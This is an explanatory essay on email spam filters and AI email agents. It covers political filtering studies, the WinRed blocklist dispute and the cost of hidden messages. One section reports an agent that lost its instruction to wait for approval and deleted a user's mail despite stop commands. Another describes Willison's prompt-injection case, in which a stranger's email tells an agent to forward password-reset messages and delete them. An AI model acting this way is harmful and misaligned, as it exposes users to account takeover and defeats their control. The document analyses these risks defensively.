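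Neither study measured how often an email agent misses a message its user needed. To measure this directly, someone would have to read the whole mailbox, mark the important messages without seeing the agent's choices, and count how many of them the agent reported. The test should also include the ordinary inbox view, because people miss messages there too.

### Errors in summaries

A summary can be wrong even when the agent has chosen the right messages. In December 2024, Apple's iPhone software combined several BBC News alerts into a summary with the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. The summary appeared under the BBC's name, and the BBC complained. In January 2025, Apple suspended summaries of alerts from news and entertainment apps.

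In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a much larger test, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31%, and 20% had major inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated information.

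Email summaries probably have a lower error rate than the answers in the study, because the assistants had to find reports on the web and decide which were current, whereas a thread summary starts from a fixed set of messages. Developers have also replaced the models that the journalists tested. The study remains relevant because fluent answers often contained errors that a reader could detect only by checking the sources.

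AI Inbox makes such checks easier by linking each task to its email. A reader who doubts that a bill is due on Friday can open the message and look. The link doesn't help with omissions, because a message that AI Inbox leaves out has no entry to click on. The BBC could complain about Apple's summary because the false claim was visible on people's phones. If the software had instead dropped the most important alert, probably nobody would have noticed.

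### When the agent loses its instructions

A long task can fill the model's context window. Many agents make room by replacing the older text with a summary, a step called compaction. The user's instructions are often among the oldest text, and if the summary omits one, the agent continues without it.

Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described such a failure in posts on X in February 2026. She had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger and triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction to wait and began deleting her mail. Yue told it to stop from her phone, but it continued until she ran to the computer running it and stopped it there.

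One user's account shows why a trial on a small inbox isn't enough, since the failure occurs only when there is enough mail to fill the model's context window. A single account can't establish how often this happens. A safeguard in the surrounding program would be more reliable than an instruction to the model. If the program required the user to click a button before it deleted anything, the mail would be safe even if the model lost the instruction.

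Yue noticed the problem because she could see messages disappearing. If the lost instruction had been "always tell me about mail from my daughter's school", the agent would have kept producing tidy briefings without the school's messages, and the user might not have found out until a teacher called. A confirmation button wouldn't prevent this, because the agent can leave a message out of a briefing without issuing a command that the program could block.

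### The security objection

Martin Fowler, a writer on software development, raises a different objection in *Agentic Email* (2026). He finds email agents very appealing, since his inbox constantly distracts him from interesting work, but he considers them too dangerous for now because of what attackers could do. An email agent reads text from strangers, has access to private information and can communicate with the outside world, a combination that the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta".

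A language model cannot reliably tell its user's instructions from instructions a stranger has written in an email. In Willison's example, an attacker emails the agent, claims that its owner wants it to forward password-reset emails to the attacker's address, and asks it to delete them from the inbox afterwards. If the agent obeys, the attacker can take over the owner's other accounts, and the deletion removes the messages that would have alerted the owner.

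Fowler describes someone who gives an email agent read-only access to their mail and no internet connection. The agent writes proposed replies in a plain text file for a person to review. This makes it much less useful, but prevents a stranger's email from making it send anything out. Fowler acknowledged in February that he knew of no major security breach from email agents and that he might be alarmist.

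The precaution also protects against accidental deletion and would have saved Yue's mail, but it doesn't solve triage. An agent with read-only access can still leave the hospital's message out of its briefing, and a person who reviews only the proposed replies won't see what is missing.

### Messages that people would have missed

One argument for email agents is that people overlook many messages on their own. A bill can sit unopened below forty newsletters until after its due date, and Google designed AI Inbox to bring this kind of message to the top. An agent can also search years of old mail for a plumber's quote that the user no longer knows how to find.

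AlDahoul and colleagues cite two pieces of evidence that AI tools save time on email. In a six-month experiment at 66 firms, workers with access to a generative AI tool spent about two hours less on email each week. In a Microsoft report, 64% of the Copilot users surveyed said the tool helped them spend less time processing email. Neither figure measures whether the tools led people to find or miss important messages.

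Whether an agent rescues more messages than it loses depends on what its user would have done without it. The table compares two invented readers, assuming that the agent misses 5% of important messages and that its misses are independent of theirs.

| Reader | Misses without an agent | Misses when relying only on the agent | Misses when checking the inbox as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overloaded | 8% | 5% | 0.4% |
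| Careful | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |

The overloaded reader benefits from the agent whether or not they keep checking the inbox, but the careful reader benefits only if they keep checking, and does worse by relying on the agent alone. The last column is probably too optimistic for both readers, because the reader and the agent may both miss a message with a dull subject line.

The figures in that column also assume that the agent leaves the inbox unchanged. If it archives messages it classifies as unimportant, the user no longer comes across them while checking the inbox. Much of an agent's appeal is also that its user can spend less time there. If the two hours a week saved come from writing replies faster, the user can keep checking as before, but if they come from reading less, the user relies more on the agent's selection.

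## Measuring wrongful filtering from outside

Google reported in 2015, using its own records, that under 0.05% of wanted mail went to spam. Outsiders can't see those records or the classifier, so they have to send or receive known messages and see where they end up. To calculate an error rate, a tester needs to know where the filter put each message and whether the recipient wanted it. Most outside tests are much better at determining where messages went than whether recipients wanted them.

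### Four ways to test a filter

The simplest method is to use new accounts. A researcher opens twenty mailboxes, subscribes them to the gardening newsletter and counts the issues that go to spam. The accounts have no history, so the count shows how the filter treats mail to a new user. It doesn't show how many wanted messages the filter hides, because these mailboxes have no real readers. The researcher also can't tell an issue that the provider rejected from one that the publisher never sent.

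To test whether a particular feature affects filtering, a tester can send paired messages, such as two copies of the newsletter that differ only in whether they contain a shortened link. Varying the order of the copies helps, in case the filter flags the second one as a duplicate. If Gmail repeatedly delivers the copy without the link and hides the other, the link made the difference. The tester still won't know why the link triggers the filter, or whether there is good reason for it.

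Spamtraps are decoy email addresses that nobody uses to sign up for anything. A publisher who sends mail to one has probably bought a mailing list, copied addresses from websites or kept old addresses for too long. Trap operators keep the addresses secret so that senders can't remove them from their lists, but this also makes the operators' counts hard for others to check. Traps measure the sender's habits rather than the filter's decisions, and a publisher who hits many traps may still have thousands of readers who want every issue.

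Panels of real inboxes come closest to measuring errors. Volunteers check their spam folders for messages they wanted and let researchers record where their mail goes. This is expensive and intrusive, and people who agree to share their mail may differ from those who refuse. Taking part can also change the result, since a volunteer who moves a newsletter out of spam trains the filter to deliver the next issue.

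### The North Carolina State study

In *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (2022), Iqbal, Khan and colleagues tested how Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo handled campaign mail before the 2020 American election. The researchers, computer scientists at North Carolina State University, opened 102 new accounts, 34 with each service, and varied the age, gender and ethnicity of their fictional owners. They signed the accounts up for emails from both main presidential candidates, 78 Senate candidates and 156 House candidates. The accounts received 318,108 emails between 1 July and 30 November 2020.

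The researchers left 22 accounts on each service untouched. In these, Gmail marked 67.6% of Republican emails as spam but only 8.2% of Democratic ones. Outlook marked most emails from both parties as spam, but more of the Democrats' (95.8%) than the Republicans' (75.4%). Yahoo also marked a higher share of Democratic emails as spam, by 14.2 percentage points.

Each service treated its 22 accounts much alike, regardless of the owner's supposed age, gender or ethnicity. In Gmail, the share of Republican mail going to spam rose as the election approached, while the Democratic share stayed below 15%. Gmail also tended to mark a larger share of each party's mail as spam in weeks when that party sent more, which may explain part of the Republican increase.

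The three services' filters leaned different ways. All three should have leaned against Republican campaigns if those campaigns had simply been worse at managing their mail, or if the whole industry were biased against Republicans. The filters may have weighed the evidence differently, or people on different services may have reported different senders as spam.

### Matching similar emails

The two parties also wrote different emails, and the filters might have been reacting to the style or subject. The researchers couldn't arrange for both parties to send identical messages, so they looked for pairs of similar emails among those they had.

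The researchers first measured ten features of each email, including its length, its readability, and how many links, images and words in capitals it contained. They then used a statistical model to estimate from these features how likely the email was to come from the party that the service had filtered more heavily. This estimate is called a propensity score. A Republican email sent to Gmail with a score of 0.70, for example, might be paired with a Democratic one at 0.69. If no Democratic email had a close enough score, they left the Republican one out. They checked that the average scores of the two matched groups were nearly equal and then compared how often the emails in each group went to spam.

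They repeated the process using words associated with six kinds of content, such as political issues, fundraising and holiday greetings. The party gaps remained in all the comparisons. Gmail's gap narrowed for emails about campaign events and political issues but stayed above 40 percentage points. It narrowed because Gmail had marked almost all Republican emails about the "radical left", Senator Lindsey Graham and South Carolina as spam. Few Democratic emails covered those subjects, so most of the Republican ones had no match.

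Matching makes it less likely that length, layout or subject caused the whole gap, but it can't account for things the researchers didn't measure. Two fundraising emails may have the same number of links and capitals while one comes from a sender whose mail is constantly reported as spam. The researchers didn't know how many people had reported each email, how long each campaign had been active or how many messages it had sent. These are serious omissions because a sender's reputation can be enough to send its mail to spam. The study therefore can't show that Gmail would have treated a campaign differently if only its party had changed.

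### What happened when users moved messages

The researchers used the other 12 accounts on each service to test three user actions, with four accounts for each. They read every email in the first group, moved everything in the inbox to spam in the second, and moved everything in spam to the inbox in the third. They moved the messages every five days from 13 September.

Reading the emails made almost no difference on any service. Moving them had a large effect in Gmail:

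| Gmail accounts | Democratic mail marked as spam | Republican mail marked as spam | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left untouched | 8.2% | 67.6% | 59.4 |
| Inbox mail moved to spam | 54.2% | 83.9% | 29.7 |
| Spam moved to inbox | 0% | 5.34% | 5.3 |

When the researchers moved inbox mail to spam, the gap between the parties halved, mainly because Gmail began sending far more Democratic mail to spam. Iqbal and colleagues count this as an increase in fairness. But the filter had become worse for a reader who wanted mail from both parties, so more equal filtering rates don't necessarily mean fewer errors.

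Moving mail out of the spam folder nearly closed Gmail's gap, so a determined user could largely correct the filter. The same action had little effect in Outlook and Yahoo. Iqbal and colleagues moved every message out of the folder, which few real users would do. They point out that people rarely open their spam folders and argue that filters should be unbiased before users train them.

### How each side used the study

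In April 2022, the Republican Party's national, Senate and House campaign committees filed a complaint about Gmail with the Federal Election Commission, which dismissed it in January 2023. The complaint, the Republican National Committee's *Illegal In-Kind Contributions Made by Google to Biden For President* (2022), described Gmail's spam rate for Republicans as more than 820% higher than for Democrats, but the rate was about 8.2 times as high, which is 724% higher. Other accounts understated the difference. Axios' *Gmail filters more likely to weed out GOP emails* (2022) said Gmail was more than 50% more likely to mark a Republican email as spam, mistaking a difference in percentage points for a relative increase.

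According to the complaint, the gap could only mean that Gmail's filter was much worse than its competitors' or that Google was deliberately helping the Democrats. Iqbal and colleagues suggested another explanation, that the filters had learned from voters who marked campaign emails as spam. They wrote that they had "no reason to believe" the services had tried to influence voters, but still found the results worrying because hidden campaign mail could affect an election whatever the cause.

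Muhammad Shahzad, one of the researchers, objected to how politicians were using the work. According to MediaPost, he told the Washington Post that nothing in the paper shows "someone is deliberately trying to turn the elections". He also told the Post that the filters were biased in their "default behavior" on new accounts, but that the pattern changed dramatically once the researchers simulated users' preferences, according to Pixel Envy's *U.S. Consulting Firm Targeted Victory Likely Driver of Misguided Spam Filter Bias*.

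In its reply to the commission, Google (2022) denied that political affiliation affected its filters and called the study flawed, arguing that 34 accounts were too few to draw conclusions about a service with 1.5 billion users. But the untouched accounts gave such similar results that adding thousands more would probably have changed little. A bigger problem is that all the accounts were new, while most people's accounts contain years of evidence about what they want.

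Google also said the researchers hadn't examined whether senders authenticated their mail, but the published version of the paper, which the Republicans attached to their complaint, includes those checks. None of the emails failed SPF or DKIM, and only 0.23% failed DMARC, so authentication failures can't explain the gap. Google was right that the study had not accounted for senders' domains, mailing lists and sending patterns.

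Like Google's critics, the security news site Krebs on Security (2025) misdescribed the study, calling it "debunked" and wrongly attributing it to political consultants. The main dispute is over what caused the differences, not whether the researchers counted the emails correctly.

### Mail in the Promotions tab

The Markup, an American news organisation, tested how Gmail sorted political mail into tabs before the 2020 presidential primaries. Its reporters opened one account in October 2019 and subscribed to emails from 231 politicians, campaigns, advocacy groups and think tanks, giving each a slightly different version of the address to trace where emails came from. Over four months they received 5,134 emails from 171 of the 231, and didn't open, move or label any of the emails.

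Gmail put 10.6% of the emails in the main inbox, 49.7% in Promotions and 39.7% in spam. It sent 63% of Pete Buttigieg's emails to the main inbox but none of Elizabeth Warren's 66 or Joe Biden's 91, although all three were Democrats running for president. Results for other groups didn't split simply between left and right either. The conservative American Enterprise Institute had 99% of its emails in the main inbox, and the Democratic Socialists of America had 75%.

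The choice of categories affects what a test finds. The Markup found 14% of Biden's emails in spam and the other 86% in Promotions. Iqbal and colleagues divided mail only into spam and inbox. Counted that way, Gmail delivered most of Biden's emails, but someone who never opens Promotions would have seen none of them. The two tests covered different periods and senders, and the Markup received no emails from Donald Trump's campaign website, so its results can't confirm or refute the party gap found later in 2020.

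It is hard to decide which placements are mistakes, even for official mail from House members' offices. Government addresses can't legally send campaign mail, yet Gmail put 25% of this mail in Promotions and 30% in spam. A reader who has stopped caring about notices from a representative's office may be happy to have them out of the way, even if they aren't promotions.

The Markup also obtained data on real subscribers from the petition site Change.org and three advocacy groups. In 2017, all four had higher open rates among Gmail users than among people with other providers. Between January and May 2018, Gmail open rates fell by at least 47% relative to those at other providers. Change.org had the largest fall, 79%. Open rates at other providers had not risen significantly, so whatever caused the change was specific to Gmail users.

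The groups suspected that Gmail had begun moving their emails to Promotions. The timing is consistent with this, but open rates don't show which tab a message was in. Several groups had also come forward because they had noticed a drop, and senders whose open rates had risen had no reason to complain. A panel that recorded which tab each message was in and whether the person opened it could have tested the explanation directly.

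### WinRed and the blocklist

A 2025 dispute over donation links showed what paired messages can reveal. Republican campaigns raise money through WinRed, and Democratic campaigns use a similar platform, ActBlue. On 30 June, Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, told Google that Gmail was flagging emails with WinRed links.

The firm had tested pairs of emails that differed only in the donation link. According to its memo, reported by the New York Post (2025), Gmail delivered the email with the ActBlue link and flagged the one with the WinRed link. The firm had an interest in the result, but Google's support staff confirmed in an email on 22 July that Gmail considered WinRed links suspicious and showed a red warning with them.

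WinRed found that the warnings came from Gmail's use of SURBL, a Dutch company's blocklist of web domains. Barrabi (2025), in *Google scraps Gmail 'blacklist' that labeled GOP fundraiser emails 'dangerous'*, reports that SURBL told WinRed on 20 August that it would remove the platform from the list. SURBL's email didn't explain why WinRed was on it.

After the New York Post contacted Google for a story published on 13 August, Google stopped using SURBL's data altogether. It said a review had found its own protections most effective, but gave no figures. emailexpert's *The Reputation Service That Got Caught in Political Crossfire*, an opinion piece in the email trade press, argues instead that Google gave in to political pressure. Either explanation fits the timing, and Google's decision to drop the list doesn't show that SURBL was wrong to include WinRed.

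In early September, Krebs on Security reported evidence supporting the listing. Koli-Lõks, an Estonian company that runs spamtraps, had received far more WinRed than ActBlue emails. Its graph showed a nearly fourfold increase in WinRed hits in the last week of July. SURBL's chief executive, Raymond Dijkxhoorn, said his company's traps showed the same difference. He said SURBL had acted because of how WinRed's mail was sent and did not care about WinRed's politics.

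WinRed disputes that account. It claims that SURBL and another blocklist company, Spamhaus, had labelled Republican content "pro-Trump political warmongering". If a description like that led SURBL to list WinRed, politics played a part in the decision. SURBL's records from the time of the listing could help settle whether it did.

The trap data have weaknesses too. The reported comparison gives the number of hits but not the number of emails sent. If campaigns using WinRed sent four times as many emails as those using ActBlue, they could hit four times as many traps even with equally good mailing lists. The surge in late July can't explain the problem that Targeted Victory reported on 30 June, although Dijkxhoorn said WinRed had consistently been the more aggressive sender. Some of Koli-Lõks's traps use domains that once belonged to real organisations, so some hits may come from outdated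 mailing lists.

Even if the listing was justified, it may have caused many correlated errors, because SURBL listed WinRed, a donation platform that many campaigns share. A candidate who emailed only willing subscribers could have a message flagged for its WinRed link because other campaigns had used bad mailing lists.

### What would separate the explanations

Unequal blocking can occur even when a filter makes errors at the same rate for everyone. Suppose two campaigns each send 1,000 emails through a filter that hides 90% of unwanted messages and 2% of wanted ones. The campaigns differ only in how many of their recipients want the mail:

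| | Campaign A | Campaign B |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted emails sent | 700 | 100 |
| Wanted emails sent | 300 | 900 |
| Unwanted emails hidden | 630 | 90 |
| Wanted emails hidden | 6 | 18 |
| Share of all emails hidden | 63.6% | 10.8% |

In these invented figures, the filter has the same error rates for both campaigns, yet the gap is almost as large as the one Iqbal and colleagues found in Gmail. Campaign B loses three times as many wanted messages as Campaign A, even though far less of its mail is hidden. Nobody can therefore judge fairness from the share of mail hidden without also knowing how much of the mail people wanted. The example doesn't show that Gmail treated the parties fairly in 2020.

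The WinRed pairs are stronger evidence about cause because only the link differed. But the two links differed both in party and in whether SURBL had listed them. A better test would add a link to a Republican site with a good reputation and one to a non-political site on the same blocklist. If Gmail delivered the Republican link and flagged the non-political one, the blocklist would be the more likely cause. If it flagged both Republican links and delivered the others, bias would become more plausible.

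A tester could also have repeated the pairs after 20 August, when SURBL agreed to remove WinRed. Gmail results would have been hard to interpret, because Google stopped using SURBL's list around the same time. Results from a provider that still used the list would have been clearer.

Other explanations call for different data, most of which outsiders don't have:

| Possible explanation | Evidence that would support it | Who could supply it |
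|---|---|---|
| Campaigns email people who never signed up | More trap hits per million emails, and missing sign-up records | Trap operators and campaigns |
| Subscribers no longer want the emails | More spam reports per thousand delivered emails, even from people who signed up | Mail providers |
| A blocklist entry is wrong | Few trap hits or complaints to justify the listing | Blocklist companies and mail providers |
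| The filter disadvantages one party | More filtering of that party's mail when complaints, reputation and sign-up records are the same | Mail providers and campaigns |

More than one of these explanations could be true. Complaints are also hard to interpret, because people may report the other party's emails out of dislike, even if they signed up for them. A provider could get better evidence by taking a small random sample of harmless messages that its filter would normally hide, delivering them to the inbox and asking recipients whether they wanted them. It could then estimate how many wanted messages from each party it hides.

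Senders can provide some evidence about their own mail, but they now have less of it. Gurley (2025), in *Goodbye reputation charts*, reported that on 30 September 2025 Google would stop showing senders its ratings of their domains and network addresses. Google kept the spam rate and delivery errors on the dashboard it gives senders.

Sometimes a filter blocks email because the sender made a mistake. Senator Marco Rubio complained to Google that Gmail was blocking all his emails and later learned that his staff hadn't set up authentication, according to The Bulwark, which cites the Washington Post. Checking for that kind of mistake is much easier than measuring political bias, so it makes sense to do it first.

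A 2026 Republican count leaves most of these questions open. Inbox.The GOP, a project that tracks where campaign mail goes, examined more than 12,000 emails over 90 days. Townhall's *This New Study Indicates That Big Tech Is Suppressing GOP Voter Engagement* reports that Gmail put 64% of Democratic emails and 46% of Republican ones in the inbox. The project says it opened and clicked on both parties' emails equally, which makes its test accounts more realistic than untouched ones, but complaints from other Gmail users can still influence where the emails land.

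The people promoting the count want Google to deliver more Republican mail, and Townhall doesn't say how many accounts the project used or how it chose the senders. The numbers could still be right, but these are reasons to ask for the emails and the list of senders, so that someone without a stake in the result can repeat the count. The gap of 18 percentage points is much smaller than the 59 points in the 2020 study, but the tests differ too much to show that Gmail has improved.

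Google has since created another opportunity to compare the parties. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google just made it easier for campaigns to send you fundraising emails* (2026) describes a programme, due to begin on 8 September, that will make it easier for political senders to bypass Gmail's spam filter. Senders must register their domains and keep spam reports below Google's usual 0.3% limit. Amanda Elliott, a Republican digital strategist, suggested that the programme might show whether her party's emails go to spam because of politics or poor sending practices.

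Complaint rates would be more useful than delivery rates, which alone wouldn't answer that question because the programme itself helps emails reach the inbox. If Republican and Democratic senders with similar lists kept their complaints equally low, it would be harder to blame any earlier difference on worse Republican mail. The comparison would need to include campaigns that didn't join or failed to stay below the limit, since those that qualify are likely to be the more careful senders in both parties.

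## Estimating what missed messages cost

The tests of campaign mail counted hidden messages but didn't measure the resulting harm. An analyst can estimate the total harm by multiplying four numbers: how many wanted messages the filter processes, the share of them it hides (its error rate), the share of the hidden ones that mattered, and the average harm to a person who misses one of those.

Suppose a provider handles a billion wanted messages a day and hides 0.05% of them, the upper limit Google gave in 2015. That is 500,000 hidden messages a day. If one in 10,000 of these costs its reader $10,000, there are 50 serious cases a day and readers lose $500,000 in total. The average loss across all billion wanted messages is a twentieth of a cent per message.

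Someone who gets 20 wanted messages a day would have an expected loss of only $3.65 a year, but the losses are concentrated in a small share of users. About 18,000 people a year lose $10,000 each, and almost all of the provider's other 50 million users lose very little.

### Why rare cases dominate the total

The next table adds the minor losses to the same invented example.

| What the reader missed | Messages a day | Cost of each | Total a day |
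|---|---|---|---|
| Something they would have skimmed | 450,000 | $0.01 | $4,500 |
| Something mildly useful, such as a discount code | 49,950 | $1 | $49,950 |
| Something serious | 50 | $10,000 | $500,000 |

The 50 serious cases make up 0.01% of the hidden messages but account for 90% of the cost. If one of them cost $1 million instead of $10,000, the day's total would rise from about $554,000 to $1.54 million.

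This makes the cost hard to measure by sampling. An auditor who read 1,000 of the hidden messages would have about a 90% chance of finding none of the serious ones, and would put the average cost of a hidden message at 11 cents instead of $1.11. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one serious case, the auditor would need to read about 30,000 messages.

The one-in-10,000 share is also an assumption. The serious cases would cost $5 million a day if the share were one in 1,000, and $50,000 a day if it were one in 100,000. Google's 0.05% figure doesn't help to choose between these shares, because it counts a lost newsletter and a lost court order equally.

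### The court order that never arrived

In March 2014, a Florida court ordered the Emerald Coast Utilities Authority to pay the other side's legal fees in a dispute over the compulsory purchase of land. According to *Failure to Risk Manage Spam Email Costs Firm Opportunity to Appeal*, by LMICK, an insurer of lawyers, the court clerk's system emailed the order to the utility's lawyers, Odom & Barlow, at 7:28 p.m. on 20 March, and the firm's server accepted it without an error. The lawyers said they didn't learn of the order until it was too late to appeal.

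The firm's server permanently deleted anything it classified as spam, without notifying the recipient or keeping a log. Experts testified that the server had probably received the order and could have deleted it, but nobody could confirm this without a log or backup.

The lawyers asked the court to reissue the order so they could appeal in time. The trial judge refused, and in August 2017 an appeals court agreed, finding that the firm had made "a conscious decision to use a defective email system" to save money. According to the ABA Journal's *Law firm's automatic deletion of spam emails is blamed for failure*, the firm's computer consultant had advised against deleting spam automatically and suggested an outside filtering service, which the firm thought too expensive. In 2015, after the order had gone missing, the firm also turned down a backup system costing $700 to $1,200 a year.

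The fees at stake were as high as $1 million, but the filter may have cost the utility less than that, because the utility lost only a chance to appeal, and the appeal might have failed. If the appeal had a 20% chance of cancelling the full $1 million, the expected loss was $200,000. The fees also went to the other side in the case, so they were a transfer between the parties rather than a net loss.

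The lawyers on the other side had a paralegal check the court's website every three weeks, and the appeals court said the same routine would have alerted Odom & Barlow in time. A hidden message does serious harm only if the reader doesn't find out some other way, so the calculation should include a fifth number, the chance that they don't. If readers in 40 of the 50 serious cases got a phone call, letter or reminder in time, the daily loss from those cases would fall from $500,000 to $100,000.

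American courts often make the recipient bear the loss. Midpage's summary of *Emerald Coast Utilities Authority v. Bear Marcus Pointe, LLC* (2017) lists earlier decisions that the ruling cited. In *Robinson v. Wix Filtration* (2010), a federal appeals court held that computer problems didn't excuse lawyers who had failed to check the court's docket, its public list of filings and orders. In *Pompi v. City of Jacksonville* (2004), by contrast, a Florida court excused a missed step because court staff had contributed to the mistake. Odom & Barlow controlled its own server, but a Gmail user bears the loss from a cutoff that Google chose, so Google has less reason than the user to count that loss.

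Court records can't show how common such losses are, because they mostly cover disputes in which the sum justified hiring a lawyer and someone worked out what had happened to the message. A patient who misses a rescheduled appointment is more likely to get a new date than to sue, and the clinic may record only that the patient didn't come.

### Missing donations

Donations look easier to value than missed appointments because every gift has an amount. In July 2026, Cameron Ellis and Lars Powell estimated that 142,126 first-time donations through WinRed were missing in 2025, a loss of $117 million. A month later, the rounded estimate appeared as a count in the headline of Buzzetti's opinion piece, *Gmail just nuked 142,000 campaign donations. They call it spam*.

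Researchers can't directly count the donations lost to a filter, so they estimate them by subtracting the donations that arrived from those they would have expected if the filter had let the emails through. The estimate depends on the comparison they use to work out the expected donations.

Comparing 2025 with 2024 would exaggerate the loss, because people give more in a presidential election year. A better comparison is 2023, the previous year without a national election. WinRed (2026) reports that it processed over $565 million in 2025, $35 million more than in 2023. But almost 2,000 new campaigns joined the platform in 2025 and should have brought in new donors, so the total could have risen even if missed messages caused a large loss.

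Democratic donations aren't a reliable benchmark either. ActBlue's *Small-Dollar Democratic Donors Give Nearly Half a Billion in Q3 2025* reports more than 600,000 new donors in the third quarter, and 55% more money than in the same quarter of 2021. Democrats had lost the White House since 2021, and opposition to a new president can prompt people to give. A researcher who expected WinRed to keep pace with ActBlue would mistake a difference in donors' enthusiasm for the effect of filtered mail.

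The most convincing test would compare WinRed donors who use Gmail with those who use other providers, week by week. If Gmail was responsible, first-time gifts from its users should have fallen while it was flagging the links, then recovered after it stopped. The Federal Election Commission's public donation records don't include email addresses, but WinRed and the campaigns have them.

### From donations to dollars

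Dividing $117 million by 142,126 gives about $823 per missing donation, which is a very large first gift from someone answering a fundraising email. According to WinRed's own figures, the average donation to House candidates on the platform fell from $38 to $23, and 4.5 million donors gave $1.8 billion over the 2024 election cycle, or about $400 each in two years. The table applies different values to the same number of missing donations.

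| Value of each missing donation | Where the value comes from | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| $23 | Average WinRed donation to House candidates | $3.3 million |
| $35 | Average ActBlue contribution, third quarter of 2025 | $5 million |
| $400 | Average WinRed donor's total for the 2024 cycle | $57 million |
| $823 | Implied by the $117 million estimate | $117 million |

A first gift is often followed by others, so the $400 row is a fairer comparison than the $23 row. Even so, $823 is twice what the average donor gave during a cycle that included a presidential election. That figure could be right if the $117 million includes gifts that new donors would have made over many years, but then much of that money wasn't lost in 2025. The typical new donor may also give less than the average, because a few very generous people raise it.

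Public records can make the average gift look larger than it is. *Scalable Amortized Variational Inference for Non-Poisson Buy-'Til-You-Die Models* (2026), a statistics paper about the timing of repeat purchases and donations, used federal records from 2019 and 2020. According to a footnote, the WinRed records in its data covered only gifts above $200. An average from such records would leave out most small donors and could easily reach several hundred dollars. A figure like $823 could come from such an average, but this doesn't show that Ellis and Powell calculated theirs that way.

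The $117 million total is also large for the period in which Gmail is known to have flagged WinRed links. Spread over the 44 days between Targeted Victory's complaint on 30 June 2025 and the New York Post's story, the loss would be about $2.7 million a day, while WinRed took in an average of about $1.5 million a day that year. The flagging may have begun earlier, since Krebs on Security quotes Targeted Victory's memo as describing a trend that was "still going on" in June and July. Over a full year, the loss would be about $320,000 a day, which is easier to believe but requires evidence that the filtering lasted that long.

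### Whether donors gave later

Some people who missed an appeal probably gave anyway. If someone who missed a July email gave $35 in September, the campaign lost only two months' use of the money. A count that stopped in August would wrongly include the $35 as a loss.

Buzzetti, who leads the conservative group Bull Moose Project, argues that small donations come almost entirely through email, where a supporter goes from the appeal to the gift by clicking a single link. On that view, a supporter who doesn't see the link has no other prompt to give. But WinRed reports rapid growth in its donation widgets and says the number of campaign merchandise stores on its platform has more than doubled. Supporters can use both without opening a fundraising email. A supporter might also respond to another campaign's appeal, although that wouldn't help if Gmail flagged every email with a WinRed link.

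Timing makes it more likely that some gifts were lost for good. In the statistics paper, nearly 30% of donors were classified as "clumpy", meaning their gifts came in bunches. Among WinRed donors whose giving centred on the week of 30 June and 4 July, the share was around 60%. Campaigns send a burst of appeals before the 30 June reporting deadline, and Independence Day follows four days later. Targeted Victory complained on the day of the deadline. Someone who gives only during such a burst may not give in September instead.

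Monthly figures could help settle whether the missing gifts were delayed or lost. If donors had only delayed, first-time gifts should have been unusually high in the autumn of 2025. If they were at their usual level, most of the missing gifts never came.

An earlier Republican estimate claimed a larger loss on less evidence. The Washington Times (2022) reported party leaders' claim that Gmail's filter had cost them $2 billion since 2019, a figure they had calculated from the North Carolina State study. Going by WinRed's totals, it raised about $3.8 billion across the 2020 and 2022 cycles, so the claimed loss is more than half of that. Converting the study's spam rates into dollars requires assuming how much the emails in spam would have raised, and the study has no donation data from which to estimate that.

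### What the same emails cost readers

The $117 million is an estimate of what campaigns lost. It would overstate the loss to everyone taken together, because a donation that a campaign loses stays in the supporter's bank account. The supporter may regret not helping the candidate, but that regret isn't worth the full amount of the gift, since they can spend the money on something else.

Campaign emails also take time from everyone who opens, reads or deletes them. Suppose each email takes two seconds of a reader's time, and that time is worth $18 an hour. Each email then uses one cent's worth of time. If the average gift is $35, a campaign that gets fewer than one donation for every 3,500 emails takes up reader time worth more than the money it raises.

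Google's 2026 programme for political senders will shift some of this cost. Strategists in both parties told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the programme could matter a great deal to candidates. One of them, the Democratic fundraiser Kenneth Pennington, predicted it would flood Gmail users with "unwanted political spam". A campaign could raise more money under the programme even if most of its readers did not want the extra mail.

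Slawson (2024) proposes in *Political Spam* to make political email quicker to deal with instead of hiding it. Campaigns would have to label their emails in the subject line and always use the same sender name. If the labels cut the time per email from two seconds to one, they would halve the time readers spend on political email without causing anyone to miss a message.

### What filters save

The economists Justin Rao and David Reiley estimated in 2012 that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, even with filters in place, and would cost them much more without filters. They put spammers' worldwide revenue at around $200 million a year, so society lost about $100 for every dollar the spammers took in. The estimate is more than a decade old and, as Slawson points out, omits the cost of false positives.

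Fraud is a smaller share of junk mail but does far more damage per message. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 21,442 complaints in 2024 about business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment. The reported losses were about $2.8 billion, or $129,000 per complaint. These attacks got past the filters, so the average loss indicates how much one false negative can cost. It doesn't measure how much money filters save.

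Estimating the savings requires knowing how many blocked messages would have succeeded. Gmail was blocking nearly 15 billion messages a day in 2022. If one in a billion would have led to a loss of $129,000, the filter prevented about $1.9 million of fraud a day. The one-in-a-billion rate is a guess. Many blocked messages are copies of the same attack, and people who saw hundreds of copies might learn to ignore them.

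Suppose the invented provider from the start of this section also stops a billion junk messages a day. If each would have taken one cent's worth of a reader's attention, the filter saves readers $10 million. If one in 10 million would have cheated somebody out of $10,000, the filter also prevents 100 frauds, worth another $1 million. The total benefit is $11 million a day, about 20 times the $554,000 that the filter's errors cost.

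That is a strong reason to have a filter, but the provider also has to decide how strict to make it. In the earlier example, raising the cutoff from 90% to 99% kept 25 wanted messages from being hidden and let through 650 more junk ones. At $1.11 for each hidden message, the change saves about $28. At 1.1 cents for each junk message shown, it costs about $7. The provider should therefore raise the cutoff, even though the filter already did far more good than harm at 90%.

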